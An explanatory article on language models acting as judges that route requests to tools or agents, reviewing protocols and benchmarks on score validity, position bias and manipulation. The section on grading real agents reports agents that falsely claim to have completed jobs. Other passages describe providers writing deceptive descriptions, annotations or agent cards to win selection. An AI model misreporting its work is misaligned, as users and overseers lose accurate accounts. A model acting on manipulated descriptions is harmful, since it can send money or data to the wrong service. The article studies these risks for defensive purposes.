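# Language models as judges of which tool or agent fits a task: reliability, ambiguity and manipulation

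## What does it mean for a language model to judge which tool or agent fits a task?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. It can only write on its own, so to do anything else it has to call a *tool*, meaning a function or service such as a database query or a weather lookup, or hand the task to an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and may itself use tools. Often several tools or agents could do the task, and a language model acts as the *judge* that chooses among these *candidates*. The judge reads the request and the *description* that each candidate's *provider* (the person or organisation that offers it) has written, then decides which candidates fit. The system then sends the request to the chosen candidate, a step called *routing*.

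This has become ordinary infrastructure. The Model Context Protocol project (2026), which maintains a common standard for connecting models to tools, reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released a new version in July. Downloads overstate use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but a number this large still suggests that the practice is not niche.

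Suppose the owner of a small firm types, "Reconcile last month's supplier payments and fix any errors," and there are three candidates for the task. Reconciling payments means comparing the firm's ledger with its bank statement and invoices to find entries that don't match. A ledger checker makes this comparison and lists the mismatches, but has read-only access. A bookkeeping agent makes the same comparison and edits the ledger. A payments agent can send money from the firm's account.

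The system gives the judge the three descriptions and the owner's sentence. The judge picks a candidate, the system routes the request to it, and the candidate starts work with whatever access the firm has given it. If the judge picks the checker, the owner gets a list but no corrections. If it picks the payments agent, money may leave the account before anyone has looked at a list. The judge makes this choice without seeing any candidate at work, using only the owner's sentence and a few lines of self-description from each provider.

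### Three ways to arrange the choice

The simplest arrangement puts every description into the model's context, the text available to it when it answers, and lets the model pick. The Model Context Protocol specification describes its tools as "model-controlled" in this sense. A server, the program that offers tools, sends a list of them to the client, the software that connects the model to the outside. The model reads the list together with the user's request and writes a call that names one tool and fills in its parameters. It doesn't have to produce a score, and without one the owner of the firm can't tell whether the bookkeeping agent was a clear or a narrow choice. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it leaves the interface to developers, and only some of them will show the owner a confirmation box.

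Putting everything in the context stops working when the collection is large. For skill files, a format for packaged instructions, Agent Skills' *Specification* estimates that a name and description take about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Ten thousand skills would therefore take up about a million tokens before the request. Large collections need *retrieval and reranking*, in which a method that uses little compute finds a short list and a more careful one orders it.

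*Intelligent System of Emergent Knowledge* (Wei and Li, 2025) describes such a pipeline for a planned network of a billion agents or more. Software first turns the task and each agent's description into vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. It keeps the agents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the task's, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A language model then scores each remaining agent against the task, and the system drops those below a cutoff. The system ranks the rest by a weighted sum of that score and several other quantities, such as speed and availability. The paper is a design document written for a foundation that issues its own crypto token, and it shows how the parts fit together but not how well they work. Under this design, a good bookkeeping agent with a thin description can be dropped at the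 vector stage, before the language model scores it.

In the remaining arrangement, an explicit judge returns a number for every candidate, as the language-model stage in that pipeline does. In a fuller version, the judge also writes down a reason. This makes the decision easier to inspect than a bare tool call, and it lets us ask more precisely than in the other arrangements what the number means.

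### A score, a justification and a threshold

Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel (2026), in *Liquid Interfaces*, give a compact formal statement of the explicit judge. Their Liquid Interface Protocol is a proposed set of rules by which agents with no shared history can agree on a piece of work, carry it out and then discard the arrangement. An agent opens by stating an intention. A language model, which they call the semantic adjudicator, takes the intention Φ, the current context Cₜ and the set of capabilities {cᵢ} that agents have declared, and maps them to a set of triples:

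(Φ, Cₜ, {cᵢ}) → {(cᵢ, sᵢ, rᵢ)}

Here sᵢ is the *suitability score* of capability cᵢ for the intention, a number from 0 to 1, and rᵢ is the *justification*, a structured account of the reasons for the judgment. Only candidates whose score exceeds an *admission threshold* stay in consideration.

In the running example, Φ is the owner's sentence. The context might include the month in question and a house rule that the owner approves all transfers. With a threshold of 0.7, an invented run of the judge could look like this:

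| Candidate | Score | Justification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping agent | 0.82 | Compares the records and can post corrections | Admitted |
| Ledger checker | 0.78 | Finds mismatches but cannot correct them | Admitted |
| Payments agent | 0.41 | Handles supplier payments, but the request does not mention a transfer | Excluded |

In the protocol, admitted candidates still have to negotiate by making offers, and execution may begin only after the parties agree. Agents can also divide the work. The checker could find the mismatches and the bookkeeping agent could correct them, provided that the parties accept the whole plan before any part of it runs. A simpler system would skip these steps and route the request to the highest-scoring candidate. In this example, a gap of 0.04 would then determine whether software edits the firm's books or only reads them.

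The threshold determines which agents enter the negotiation, but nobody has justified its value. Raising it to 0.8 would leave only the bookkeeping agent, while lowering it to 0.4 would admit an agent that can send money. Correa de Sá and colleagues call the threshold "configurable" but give neither a value nor a method for finding one. The meaning of the score is also unclear, because they want the judge to combine topical relevance, ability to meet the constraints, hidden dependencies and fit with the context into one figure. The checker's 0.78 could mean that it covers about four fifths of the job, that the owner would be satisfied about four times in five, or merely that its description is about the right subject. A sensible threshold for one of these meanings would be arbitrary for another.

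The paper's reason for using a language model is that agents in an open network describe themselves loosely and incompletely, and comparing vectors cannot establish whether a candidate satisfies a constraint. The model is optional, and an implementer could use retrieval or a hybrid instead without changing the rest of the protocol. The protocol also limits how much uncertainty may remain after a negotiation and lets past outcomes adjust the scores. The paper argues that recording the rationale makes decisions auditable.

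Correa de Sá and colleagues present the paper as conceptual, formal and architectural work and leave empirical evaluation for later, so it gives equations for a judge but no evidence that a judge built this way picks well. They also acknowledge that the cryptographic identity the protocol gives each agent proves who is making an offer, but not that the agent can do what it has declared or that it has declared everything it does. The payments agent's provider could pass every identity check and still describe its product as a read-only auditor.

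### What the judge reads

The model's judgement then depends on the candidates' descriptions, whose format varies with the kind of candidate. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool definition has a name and a schema that states which inputs the tool expects. It may also include a display title, icons, an output schema, a free-text description of what the tool does, and annotations. Software can check an input against the schema, but there is no comparable check that the free text matches the tool's behaviour. Names can also mislead because they only have to be unique within one server, so a client connected to two servers may find two different tools called "search".

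The annotations can't by themselves settle the owner's worry about money leaving the account, because the provider sets them. They include a label for tools that only read and another for tools that may destroy data. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) point out that a server can claim its tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway. When the annotations were first discussed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and to require clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. The documentation for one programming library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on such hints.

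By default, the protocol treats a tool without annotations as able to modify things, possibly destructively. That is a sensible default, but the maintainers acknowledge that clients vary in how strictly they follow it, and that in practice most treat installing a server as proof of trust. The ledger checker is labelled read-only in both its description and its annotations, but both labels come from the same source, so the second adds no independent assurance. Neither label prevents the checker from editing the ledger, whereas an account without write permission would.

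Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, a provider advertises an agent by publishing an *agent card*, a structured file at a standard address on its website. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the card as a "self-describing manifest". In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) identified four of the card's 14 fields as containing natural language for a model to interpret: the agent's name, its description, its list of skills and the details of its provider. The other ten hold information such as version numbers, web addresses, supported data formats and authentication methods.

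The skills list is the most detailed of the four. According to Google Cloud's documentation, each entry has a name, a description, tags and examples, which can be sample requests. A bookkeeping provider may legitimately include "reconcile supplier payments" among its examples, and the owner's request will then match the card almost word for word. The choosing agent downloads the card, copies the free-text fields into its model's context, and decides whether to call the advertised agent. No person needs to be involved. Providers can sign their cards cryptographically, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card from a real company can still contain deceptive claims about what the agent does. The cryptographic identities in *Liquid Interfaces* have the same limit.

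Skill files are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Agent Skills requires a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The judge reads even less here because an agent loads only those two items when it starts up, and loads the full instructions after it has decided to activate the skill. Someone packaging the firm's reconciliation routine as a skill would have about 1,000 characters to persuade the model to choose it, and any step that posts corrections to the ledger might appear only in the instructions that the model reads afterwards. Under the format's guidance, writers should state what the skill does and when to use it, and include keywords that help agents recognise relevant tasks. The guidance gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. This is good advice for honest writers, but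 it also makes writing for the judge part of the format, and it will not always be easy to tell a clear description from a promotional one.

A tool's description can be misleading even when its developer acts in good faith. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of tool descriptions under the Model Context Protocol, reports that developers choose servers largely by loosely constrained free-text descriptions, which often misstate or leave out important facts about the tool. A bookkeeping agent's description might fail to mention that it posts corrections without asking first, because its developer took that for granted.

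### Matchmaking by formal rules

Software systems matched programs to tasks long before language models could read descriptions of them. In the Contract Net protocol, from around 1980, a manager program announces a task, other programs bid for it, and the manager awards the work to one of them. Wei and Li cite it as an inspiration and keep a bidding round in their own design. Later systems added a matchmaker that stored advertisements and compared them with requests. Sycara, Widoff and colleagues (2002), in *Larks*, designed a language for this in which providers and requesters fill in the same form, with slots for the context, the input and output types, logical constraints on each, definitions of the words used and, optionally, a plain-text comment. One example advertises a service that sorts lists of whole numbers, with the constraint that a list has at most 100 items. The matchmaker could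 pass a request and an advertisement through five filters, which compared their contexts, overall profiles, similarity, input and output types, and logical constraints. Agents could bring their own definitions but had to build them from a shared basic vocabulary.

Work on web services extended this idea with ontologies, formal hierarchies of concepts in which a sedan is a kind of car and a car is a kind of vehicle. In OWL-S, the Ontology Web Language for Services, a provider lists a service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities* (Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues, 2002) used its forerunner, DAML-S, and defined four degrees of match. If a requester wants sedans and a service advertises cars, the match is *exact*, because a provider who advertises a category commits to supplying every type directly beneath it. If the service advertises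 vehicles in general, the match is *plug-in*, because the service probably offers something suitable but the provider has not committed to supplying sedans. If the requester wants vehicles and the service offers only sedans, the match is *subsumes*, and the service meets only part of the need. If the concepts have no such relation, the match *fails*. When a request has several outputs, the weakest output match determines the overall degree, and inputs are used only to break ties. Paolucci and colleagues worried that providers would advertise everything in order to match every request, and hoped that ranking by degree would make this less effective.

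This scheme put the burden on the people who had to write the forms. Both sides needed a formal language and compatible ontologies, and a service could not be found if its provider had chosen the wrong concept. Researchers gradually loosened the scheme. Klusch, Fries and Sycara, in *OWLS-MX*, also compared the words in two descriptions when strict logic found no match, and reported that this improved results. Klusch and Kaufer (2008), in *WSMO-MX*, described their own hybrid method as part of a wider move away from demanding logical reasoning "with impractical assumptions".

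A language model can connect "fix any errors" with "posts correcting entries" even though nobody has encoded the relation, and it can read a description written by a provider who knows nothing about ontologies. This is a large gain, and an open market of agents is hard to imagine without it. But language models lack the predictability of the older ontology-based matcher. Given the same ontology and the same forms, that matcher returned the same degree of match every time, and anyone who doubted a result could trace it up the tree of concepts, which isn't possible with a language model's score of 0.82.

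The older forms also had a slot for effects. In Paolucci and colleagues' example, buying a book has the effect of charging a credit card. For the firm's request, that slot would have made the payments agent easy to tell from the other two candidates, as long as the agent's provider filled it in honestly. An agent card has no such field, and a tool's annotations offer only a few yes-or-no hints.

The problem of uncalibrated match scores predates language models. In *LOG4SWS.KOM*, Schulte, Lampe and colleagues criticized earlier systems for converting degrees of match into numbers without specifying how to calibrate them. A judge that directly outputs a score of 0.82 has the same problem, and its score also lacks the four defined categories on which the earlier numbers were based.

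### Validity, consistency, ambiguity and manipulation

That 0.82 can be wrong in several ways, and each needs its own kind of evidence. *Validity* is the degree to which the score measures what it is meant to measure, here success at the task. The bookkeeping agent may have an excellent description and still get the reconciliation wrong. Only a record of finished work could show how often candidates with high scores fail.

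*Consistency* means giving the same judgment when the case is repeated or changed only in ways that should not matter. If the ledger checker loses to the bookkeeping agent but beats it once it is listed first, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, and we can know this without running either candidate. Consistent verdicts are not necessarily right, though. A judge that gave every candidate 0.82 every time would be perfectly consistent but useless for choosing between them.

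Ambiguity is a property of the request. "Fix any errors" may mean correcting the ledger or paying a supplier what the firm still owes. The payments agent's score of 0.41 is reasonable on the first reading and much too low on the second, and more careful scoring won't reveal which one the owner meant.

Manipulation requires someone who gains from it. The payments agent's provider writes the text that the judge reads, and must raise the agent's score from 0.41 to above 0.7 for it to be considered for work on the firm's accounts. Tests with random rewordings would not settle whether the provider can do this, because a score that barely changes under most rewordings might still pass 0.7 if the provider tries fifty versions and keeps the best.

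## Does a high suitability score predict that the tool or agent will succeed?

The judge's 0.82 for the bookkeeping agent is a prediction, based on a description, of how well the agent will do the work. Testing such predictions requires giving many agents the same jobs, grading the results, and comparing the grades with a judge's ranking of the agents. *AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026), published in April, reports a test of this kind on thousands of real agents. A language model ranked the candidates clearly better than chance, but its ranking was still far from the order of their actual performance.

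### Grading real agents

Wu and colleagues collected 9,759 agents from OpenAI's GPT store, Google Cloud's marketplace and the AgentAI platform, of which 7,867 could be run by software. GPT-5.2 then wrote 2,952 concrete queries that an agent could attempt directly, such as a request to turn a particular *Nature* article into a structured outline, and 259 high-level goals, such as monitoring and comparing news sources. Of the concrete queries, 500 combine subtasks that may need different agents. The high-level goals are too general to grade directly, so each comes with about ten concrete queries, and an agent's result on the goal is its average over them.

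The benchmark contains 66,740 runs, because running every agent on every query would take more than 20 million. Three retrieval methods jointly picked twenty agents for each query. A language model graded each response from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as success. Wu and colleagues dropped queries that every agent or no agent completed, because those can't separate good candidates from bad ones. For a task with several parts, an agent's true score is the share of parts it completed.

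"Success" therefore means that a language model approved of the response. To check the grading, three annotators with PhD-level training in AI judged 500 of the runs and agreed with the model on success or failure in 96.67% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.93. This agreement is very high, but it concerns how a response reads. Reading the response is enough to judge an outline, but checking a claim that a ledger is now correct requires opening the ledger.

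Model graders have a poor record on that kind of work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how well language models distinguish agents that finished a job from agents that falsely claimed to have finished. It uses AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen real success gets a better score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. In simulated customer-service tasks, five judge models with various prompts never exceeded 0.65. In another set of tasks, GPT-4o reached only 0.537, even after an explicit reminder that an agent that has only read data cannot have completed a job that required changing it. These judges are older models, but a similar grader might well accept a claim from the read-only ledger checker that it had fixed all the errors, and kappa on article outlines does not guard against that.

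### How NDCG scores a ranking

The benchmark compares each ranking with the true scores by a standard measure called normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. If the candidate in position i has true score sᵢ, then

DCG = Σ sᵢ / log₂(i + 1), and NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order).

First place counts in full, second place counts for 63% and third for half. A perfect order gets 1.

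Suppose that the bookkeeping agent would do the owner's whole job (true score 1), the ledger checker half of it (0.5) and the payments agent none (0). The right order scores 1 + 0.5 × 0.63 = 1.32. A judge that puts the checker first scores 0.5 + 1 × 0.63 = 1.13, so its NDCG is 1.13 / 1.32, or about 0.86. A system that routes to the top candidate would then have sent the work to a tool that can't correct anything, even though 0.86 looks like a good score. Even the reverse of the right order, with the payments agent first, gets 0.62, and a random order of these three averages 0.81. An NDCG figure is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for random order. NDCG@5 counts only the first five positions, and Wu and colleagues multiply it by 100.

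### What the rankings achieved

Retrieval did poorly. On concrete queries, the best method was ToolRet, a retriever trained on tool documentation. About four of the twenty agents it returned were successful, and it found 28% of the agents known to succeed. On high-level goals it found 7%, and only 3% of its lists of twenty covered every part of the goal. These figures are rough because nobody ran most of the agents on most of the queries, so a retriever gets no credit for returning an untested agent that would have succeeded. The comparison also favours ToolRet because it was one of the three methods used to choose which agents to test.

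For reranking, each method put twenty candidates in order. Completeness at five is the share of tasks whose first five candidates include at least one successful agent for every subtask.

| Ranking method | Queries: NDCG@5 | Queries: completeness at 5 | Goals: NDCG@5 | Goals: completeness at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 51.0 | 61.0% | 48.3 | 0% |
| Tool-Rank 4B | 64.5 | 59.5% | 61.1 | 0.5% |
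| Qwen Reranker 4B | 64.5 | 62.5% | 60.6 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.6 | 56.5% | 64.7 | 0% |

GPT-5.2 beat random ordering by about 14 points on queries and 16 on goals, between a quarter and a third of the gap between random and perfect ordering. On queries, it only matched Tool-Rank 4B, a much smaller model trained to rank tools. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 had a modest advantage only on the high-level goals, possibly because it could infer unstated requirements.

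When a system routes a task to only one candidate, the top of the ranking matters most. On queries, GPT-5.2's first choice was on average 64% as good as the best one available, compared with 51% for a random pick. Reading the descriptions therefore helped the judge, but a firm that relied on its choices would often use the wrong agent. In a further run with fuller documentation, the correlation between GPT-5.2's ranking and the true ranking was about 0.25 on queries and 0.40 on goals, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

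On queries, random order scored higher for completeness than ten of the eleven rankers, including GPT-5.2, and higher than all eleven when the rankers had fuller documentation. These differences may be noise, so they don't show that judges are worse than chance. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 queries, so GPT-5.2's deficit of 4.5 points would be about nine queries. Random order also rose from 61.0% to 66.5% between the two runs, although documentation can't affect it. Still, nothing here suggests that the rankings helped to cover a whole request. One possible reason is that a ranker fills the top places with similar agents that are all good at the same part. For the firm, the top five agents might all be excellent at checking ledgers, with none able to post the corrections.

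For every ranker, the first five candidates covered less than 1% of the high-level goals. Much of this is due to the difficulty of the test, since five agents together had to cover about ten queries.

### Which way the design pushes the results

The reranked lists held only the twenty agents with the highest true scores for the task. Leaving out agents that any judge could reject from their descriptions, such as weather agents and logo designers, makes descriptions look less informative than they would be in an open market. This is a reasonable test of the last step in a pipeline, after retrieval has removed the obvious mismatches, but not of the whole pipeline. The benchmark also guarantees that some agent can do the task, whereas a real request may have no suitable agent. When Wu and colleagues tried retrieval on 200 queries from two outside benchmarks, one of hard academic questions and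 one of financial research, the methods kept roughly the same relative order but did notably worse.

Two other design choices favour the judge. First, GPT-5.2 wrote the queries from the agents' own documentation, so a query tends to ask for something that at least one agent's description offers. The owner of the firm wrote her sentence without reading any agent cards. Second, Wu and colleagues could give an agent 0.5 instead of 1 for completing a task its documentation didn't cover. They reasoned that such a success is less reliable, which is plausible, but they did not show it. The discount also makes the correct score depend partly on the description, so a judge that reads descriptions gets some credit for predicting what they say.

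Each pairing of query and agent was run little more than once on average. An agent that succeeds half the time is therefore labelled a success or a failure by chance, and a ranker cannot predict which from the agent's description. This lowers every ranker's score.

These effects don't cancel exactly, and nobody has measured their sizes. The gap between description and performance is probably real, because it appeared despite two choices that should have narrowed it. Its size with repeated runs and an unrestricted pool is much less certain.

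The experiment also compared only rankings, so it can't show whether candidates scored 0.82 succeed 82% of the time, or whether 0.7 is a sensible admission threshold.

### Relevant skills that do not help

Most of the later evidence concerns skills, and much of it uses SkillsBench, a benchmark in which experts matched tasks to skills. A program checks the finished work, so the grades don't depend on a model's impression.

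He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared relevance scores with outcomes in *From Relevance to Execution Utility*. For each of 72 tasks, a retriever chose a bundle of eight skills. The researchers also made three altered versions of each bundle by deleting the top-ranked skill, adding an irrelevant one or replacing one with a similar skill, which gave 288 runs. The rank correlation between a bundle's relevance and its result was −0.09 or −0.13, depending on how they combined the skills' scores. Relevance was slightly worse than chance at predicting whether a run would at least partly succeed, with AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.42. The agent at least partly succeeded on 25 tasks when the top-ranked skill was deleted, compared with 23 when it had the original bundle.

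The result is weaker evidence about language-model judges than it looks, because the scores came from a formula that spreads relevance through a graph of related skills, and each bundle ran only once. The correlation also pools tasks of very different difficulty, so it drops when a highly relevant bundle fails because its task is very hard. That makes it an unfair test of scores used to choose among candidates for one request, but quite a fair test of scores used as an admission threshold, since a fixed cutoff of 0.7 depends on scores meaning the same thing across requests.

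The problem looks milder when skills are compared within the same task. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 23 tasks that need a single skill and ran each with the benchmark's own skill and with the five most relevant alternatives from a collection of 37,596. They did this in three setups, including one built on GPT-5.5. In 23% of the resulting groups, a lower-ranked skill did better than the first choice. In the rest, the first choice did best or tied for best.

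Cheng and colleagues then split each task into the basic operations it required and ranked the skills by how many of these they supported, rather than by general relevance. The success rate of the first choice rose by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points. The idea is promising, but the evidence is still limited, since one task out of 23 accounts for 4.35 points. The method would suit the owner's request because finding mismatches and posting corrections are separate operations, and the ledger checker supports only one of them, however relevant its description is.

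A judge can also recommend skills too often. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) asked a language model whether to load a given skill for each of 160 logic and medical-calculation questions. The model's answer was yes for 98.8% of them. A simple rule based on earlier results loaded the skill for only 26.3%, and the agent's success rate was 91.3% with either method. The skills were nearly all relevant, but the agent could usually answer without them.

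An agent can succeed at a task without the chosen tool having helped. In 240 paired runs, Guo and colleagues gave the agent the same question with and without the skill. It answered correctly 227 times with the skill, but on 204 of those questions it was also correct without it. The skill changed 23 answers from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. A firm that counted only finished reconciliations would credit the routing for jobs that almost any candidate could have done.

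### Where matching does pay

Relevance is still useful. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched about 80,000 skills for 75 tasks and gave the results to four coding agents. The agents completed 14.9% of the tasks without skills, 25.8% with the first choice of a strong off-the-shelf ranking system, 27.6% with the first choice of a small system trained for the purpose, and 32.7% with skills chosen by experts. Automatic matching thus delivered well over half of the gain from expert-chosen skills.

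Most of that benefit came from finding a broadly suitable skill. The trained system put a correct skill first about eight percentage points more often than the off-the-shelf one, but this raised task success by less than two points, and Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the difference was significant. General-purpose judges were less accurate at fine distinctions than the small trained system. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini put a correct skill first in shortlists of twenty 67% and 66% of the time, compared with 74% for the trained system. Both are smaller versions of larger models, so their results don't show the best a judge can do.

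Those figures count a choice as "correct" if it matched the experts' label, whether or not it was useful. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pools of 5 to 100 skills that always included the labelled one. As the pools grew, the labelled share of the skills that agents used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while task success stayed roughly level (36.4% to 39.3%). Agents sometimes failed with the labelled skill and sometimes succeeded with a related one. When Jiang and colleagues asked agents only to pick the useful skills from a pool of five, about 79% of the picks were correct if the alternatives were dissimilar and 53% if they were similar, as they are in a shortlist.

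In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of tasks when told to load the hand-made skills and 51.2% when it could decide for itself. Adding distracting skills reduced this to 43.5%, and making the agent search a collection of 34,000 skills reduced it to 40.1%. With the hand-made skills removed from the collection, it completed 38.4%, compared with 35.4% with no skills. Two weaker models scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower with retrieved skills than with none, but these differences may be due to chance.

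The hand-made skills in that experiment nearly spelled out the solutions, so the starting point of 55.4% overstates how well skills work in general. The drop to 51.2% is still informative, because every skill the agent needed was available and it only had to recognise them. It loaded all of them in 49% of runs, and in 31% when distractors were added.

Liu and colleagues also report one result in favour of scoring by a language model. GPT-5.4 rated sets of retrieved skills from 1 to 5 for relevance and coverage. When the average rating was high, letting the agent rewrite the skills for the task usually improved its results. When it was low, the gains were small or absent. One model was an exception, as its success rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7% after rewriting despite a fairly high rating of 3.83. A judge's average score over many cases may still indicate the quality of a collection, even if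 its score for a single candidate is unreliable.

The quality of the retrieved skills matters even when their number is fixed. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) describes an experiment in which a skill library was split in half by measured usefulness, and agents retrieved the same number of skills from one half or the other. On a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, agents completed 15.4% of the tasks with the more useful half and 10.2% with the less useful half.

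These studies agree, but they are not fully independent. Five of them draw on SkillsBench, mostly on overlapping sets of fewer than 90 tasks, so a peculiarity of that benchmark would affect all five. A skill also only gives instructions to an agent that already has its own abilities, whereas the payments agent brings its own software and access to the firm's money. A poor skill often makes no difference because the agent can ignore it, but the owner can't count on that when she hands the whole job to the wrong agent.

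### What the descriptions leave out

Part of the gap comes from the descriptions rather than the judge. In the collection that Zheng and colleagues used, the median description had 21 words and the median set of full instructions had 704. When they hid the instructions, the share of cases in which the strongest off-the-shelf system ranked a correct skill first fell from 68% to 24%. They then had a language model write new descriptions of the correct skills from the full instructions, and the figure rose to 61%. That probably overstates the benefit of better descriptions, since the competing skills kept their old ones. Even so, a judge that sees only names and descriptions, as the skill format provides at startup, lacks most of the information that would help it.

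Longer descriptions will not be enough if they all list the same things. *Skill++* (November 2026), a paper on rewriting descriptions for routing, points out that a description based on a skill's own instructions tends to repeat abilities shared by many similar skills. Other descriptions leave out work the skill can do, so the router misses the skill for requests it suits. The paper's method adds what is distinctive about a skill and lists related work the skill does not cover. In the running example, adding "does not post corrections" to the ledger checker's description would give the judge more information than another sentence about how thoroughly it compares records.

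Some of the missing information is about the system that will use the candidate. Cheng and colleagues ran 87 tasks with the same skills under nine combinations of model and supporting software. On 37% of the tasks, the skills helped some combinations and hurt others, in part because some agents struggled to follow the procedures a skill recommended. A skill's author can't put this in the description, because it depends on who uses the skill. An agent that comes with its own model avoids part of the problem, but its provider can replace that model at any time. The bookkeeping agent's card would stay the same after such a change, so a judge that relied on it would have no basis for changing its score of 0.82.

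## Does the judge give the same answer when nothing important has changed?

The bookkeeping agent's score of 0.82 could change for reasons unrelated to the agent, and it takes four tests to tell them apart. Repeating the same prompt measures how much the score varies by chance. Listing the candidates in another order shows whether position affects the verdict. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning shows whether the verdict depends on the choice of words. Giving the same prompt to another model shows how much the verdict depends on the model. A judge can pass any one of these tests and fail the others, so calling a judge "consistent" means little until we know which test it passed.

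### Repeating a choice of tools

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 tasks, such as looking up a contact or finding a free slot in a calendar, and ran each task ten times with the same prompt. The models could call ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. Yagubyan left the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, at the common default of 1.0.

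To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one sequence of tool calls into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run called the ledger checker and then the bookkeeping agent, and another called only the bookkeeping agent, their similarity would be 0.5. The average similarity was 0.87. GPT-4.1-mini was the most consistent at 0.92, while Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.71 and used an average of 3.3 different sequences per task.

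The inputs the models passed to the tools varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69. Yagubyan considers this variation harmless because it did not predict failure, and many of the differences were trivial, such as a capital letter. But the inputs to the payments agent would include the payee and the amount, where variation could do harm.

Runs were correct more often when the tool sequence was stable. Where the similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which counted a run as wrong if it left out a required tool. The experiment shows that models usually repeat their plan. But its tools did different jobs, so it provides little evidence about how models choose between competitors, and the firm also needs to know whether a model would pick the same provider again.

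### Choosing between equivalent tools

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, studied competing providers directly. From a large catalogue of real web services on the RapidAPI marketplace, they picked out similar services for several common tasks, such as translation or weather forecasting, by comparing their descriptions as vectors. GPT-4 then removed any that could not do the same job. After a manual check, ten groups of five tools remained. For each group, GPT-4 wrote 100 requests that all five tools could meet, and the researchers removed requests that favoured one provider.

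They sent each request to a model five times and rotated the list so that every tool came first once. They then measured how far the choices were from an even split:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i (for tool bias) or to position i in the list (for position bias). An even split gives 0, and the maximum with five tools is 0.8. Because of the rotation, a model that always picked the same tool would get 0.8 for tool bias and 0 for position bias. A model that always picked the first tool on the list would get the reverse.

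| Model | Tool bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

If all of DeepSeek's position bias favoured the first tool listed, that tool would get about 70% of the choices instead of 20%. Blankenstein and colleagues also average the two biases into one figure, which ranges from 0.25 for Qwen3 to 0.38 for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini. These figures are less moderate than they look, because always choosing the first tool would score only 0.4.

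Averaging the two biases also mixes different problems. Position bias is an inconsistency, whereas a steady preference for one tool is consistent and harms the user only if another tool is better. Splitting calls evenly is mainly a matter of fairness to providers, who often earn money per call. Some tools in the study got up to ten times as many calls as a competitor treated as equivalent. However, no one ran the tools and compared the results to confirm that they were equivalent, so some preferences may reflect real differences. More random choices also score as less biased. When the researchers raised GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2, its combined bias fell from 0.350 to 0.285.

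Position mattered most when a model had no favourite tool. Groups with a strong tool bias tended to show little position bias, and vice versa. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found something similar when testing two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, in a preregistered study (one whose hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the data came in). Each trial offered two tools, and when their listings were identical, the models chose the first 86% of the time.

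Picking the first of two identical tools does no harm, so the results for tools that differ are more useful. When the listings were equivalent but not identical, the gap was 47 points for nano and 78 for mini. Nano's gap disappeared when one tool lacked the region or language that the request needed. If nano's pattern holds more widely, list order would rarely lead a judge to pick a candidate that plainly can't do the job, but it could easily decide between the bookkeeping agent and a close competitor.

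A fixed correction for position would not work, because the direction of the bias varies. In an exploratory part of Wang's study, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 picked the first of two neutral listings in 80% to 97% of trials, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 21%. Nano's bias also reversed, favouring the second position by 71 points in trials where one tool had promotional text and a numerical limit too small for the task.

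### Filtering, then choosing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues tried a two-step remedy. A small model, Qwen3-14B, lists every tool that could handle the request, and software then picks one of them at random. They tested the first step on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, two to five of them suitable. Of the tools the model kept, 99.6% were suitable, and it kept 88.6% of the suitable ones. It found exactly the right set for 69% of requests. With this method in front of GPT-4.1 mini, tool bias fell from 0.338 to 0.108 and position bias from 0.422 to 0.079.

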